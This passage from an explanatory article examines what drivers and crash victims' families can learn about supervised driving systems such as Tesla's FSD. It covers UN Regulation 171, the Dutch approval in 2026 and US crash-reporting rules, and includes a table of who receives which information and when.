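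A family would have a strong reason to sue in the first case and a weaker one in the second, but they can't tell from the published report which case theirs was. They might not even know that the software was on. Florida generally allows two years to sue over a wrongful death, so a family could run out of time before anyone connected the death to the software.

### What drivers can find out beforehand

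The public gets crash reports after the harm has happened, and without mileage data nobody can work out from them how often a system fails. The rules on informing drivers in advance mostly cover explaining what the system is for.

UN Regulation 171, which Europe and many other countries use to approve supervised systems, has been in force since September 2024. It requires carmakers to give drivers clear information about how a system works, its limits and the driver's responsibility. It also bars them from describing the system in a way that misleads people about what it can do. The car must show whether the system is on and warn a driver who stops paying attention.

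The Netherlands approved FSD under this regulation on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of assessment. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reports that the approval is provisional for at least 36 months and leaves the driver responsible, and that an EU-wide vote was due in October. If a driver ignores the warnings, FSD hands back control, and if they still don't respond, the car comes to a controlled stop. The Dutch regulator kept its reasoning secret at Tesla's request, so European owners can read Tesla's instructions and test summary, but not how the regulator judged them.

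The US doesn't apply Regulation 171, and carmakers there certify their own cars. California comes closest, with a law passed in 2022 that requires sellers to give buyers a separate notice describing what a supervised system does and what its limits are.

| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, on-screen warnings and California's notice of limits | Drivers | Before a failure |
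| Information required by UN Regulation 171 | Drivers in countries that apply it | Before and during use |
| Dutch safety assessment of FSD | The regulator and Tesla | Before approval |
| Full crash report | NHTSA | Within five days of the company's notice |
| Redacted crash report | Anyone | After NHTSA publishes it |
| Detailed logs and video | The carmaker, then sometimes regulators, drivers or courts | After a crash |

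None of these rules requires a carmaker to tell drivers how often its system fails in glare, fog or closed lanes. A driver can learn from the manual that bright sun may affect the cameras, but may have to sue to find out whether it affected them during a particular failure.
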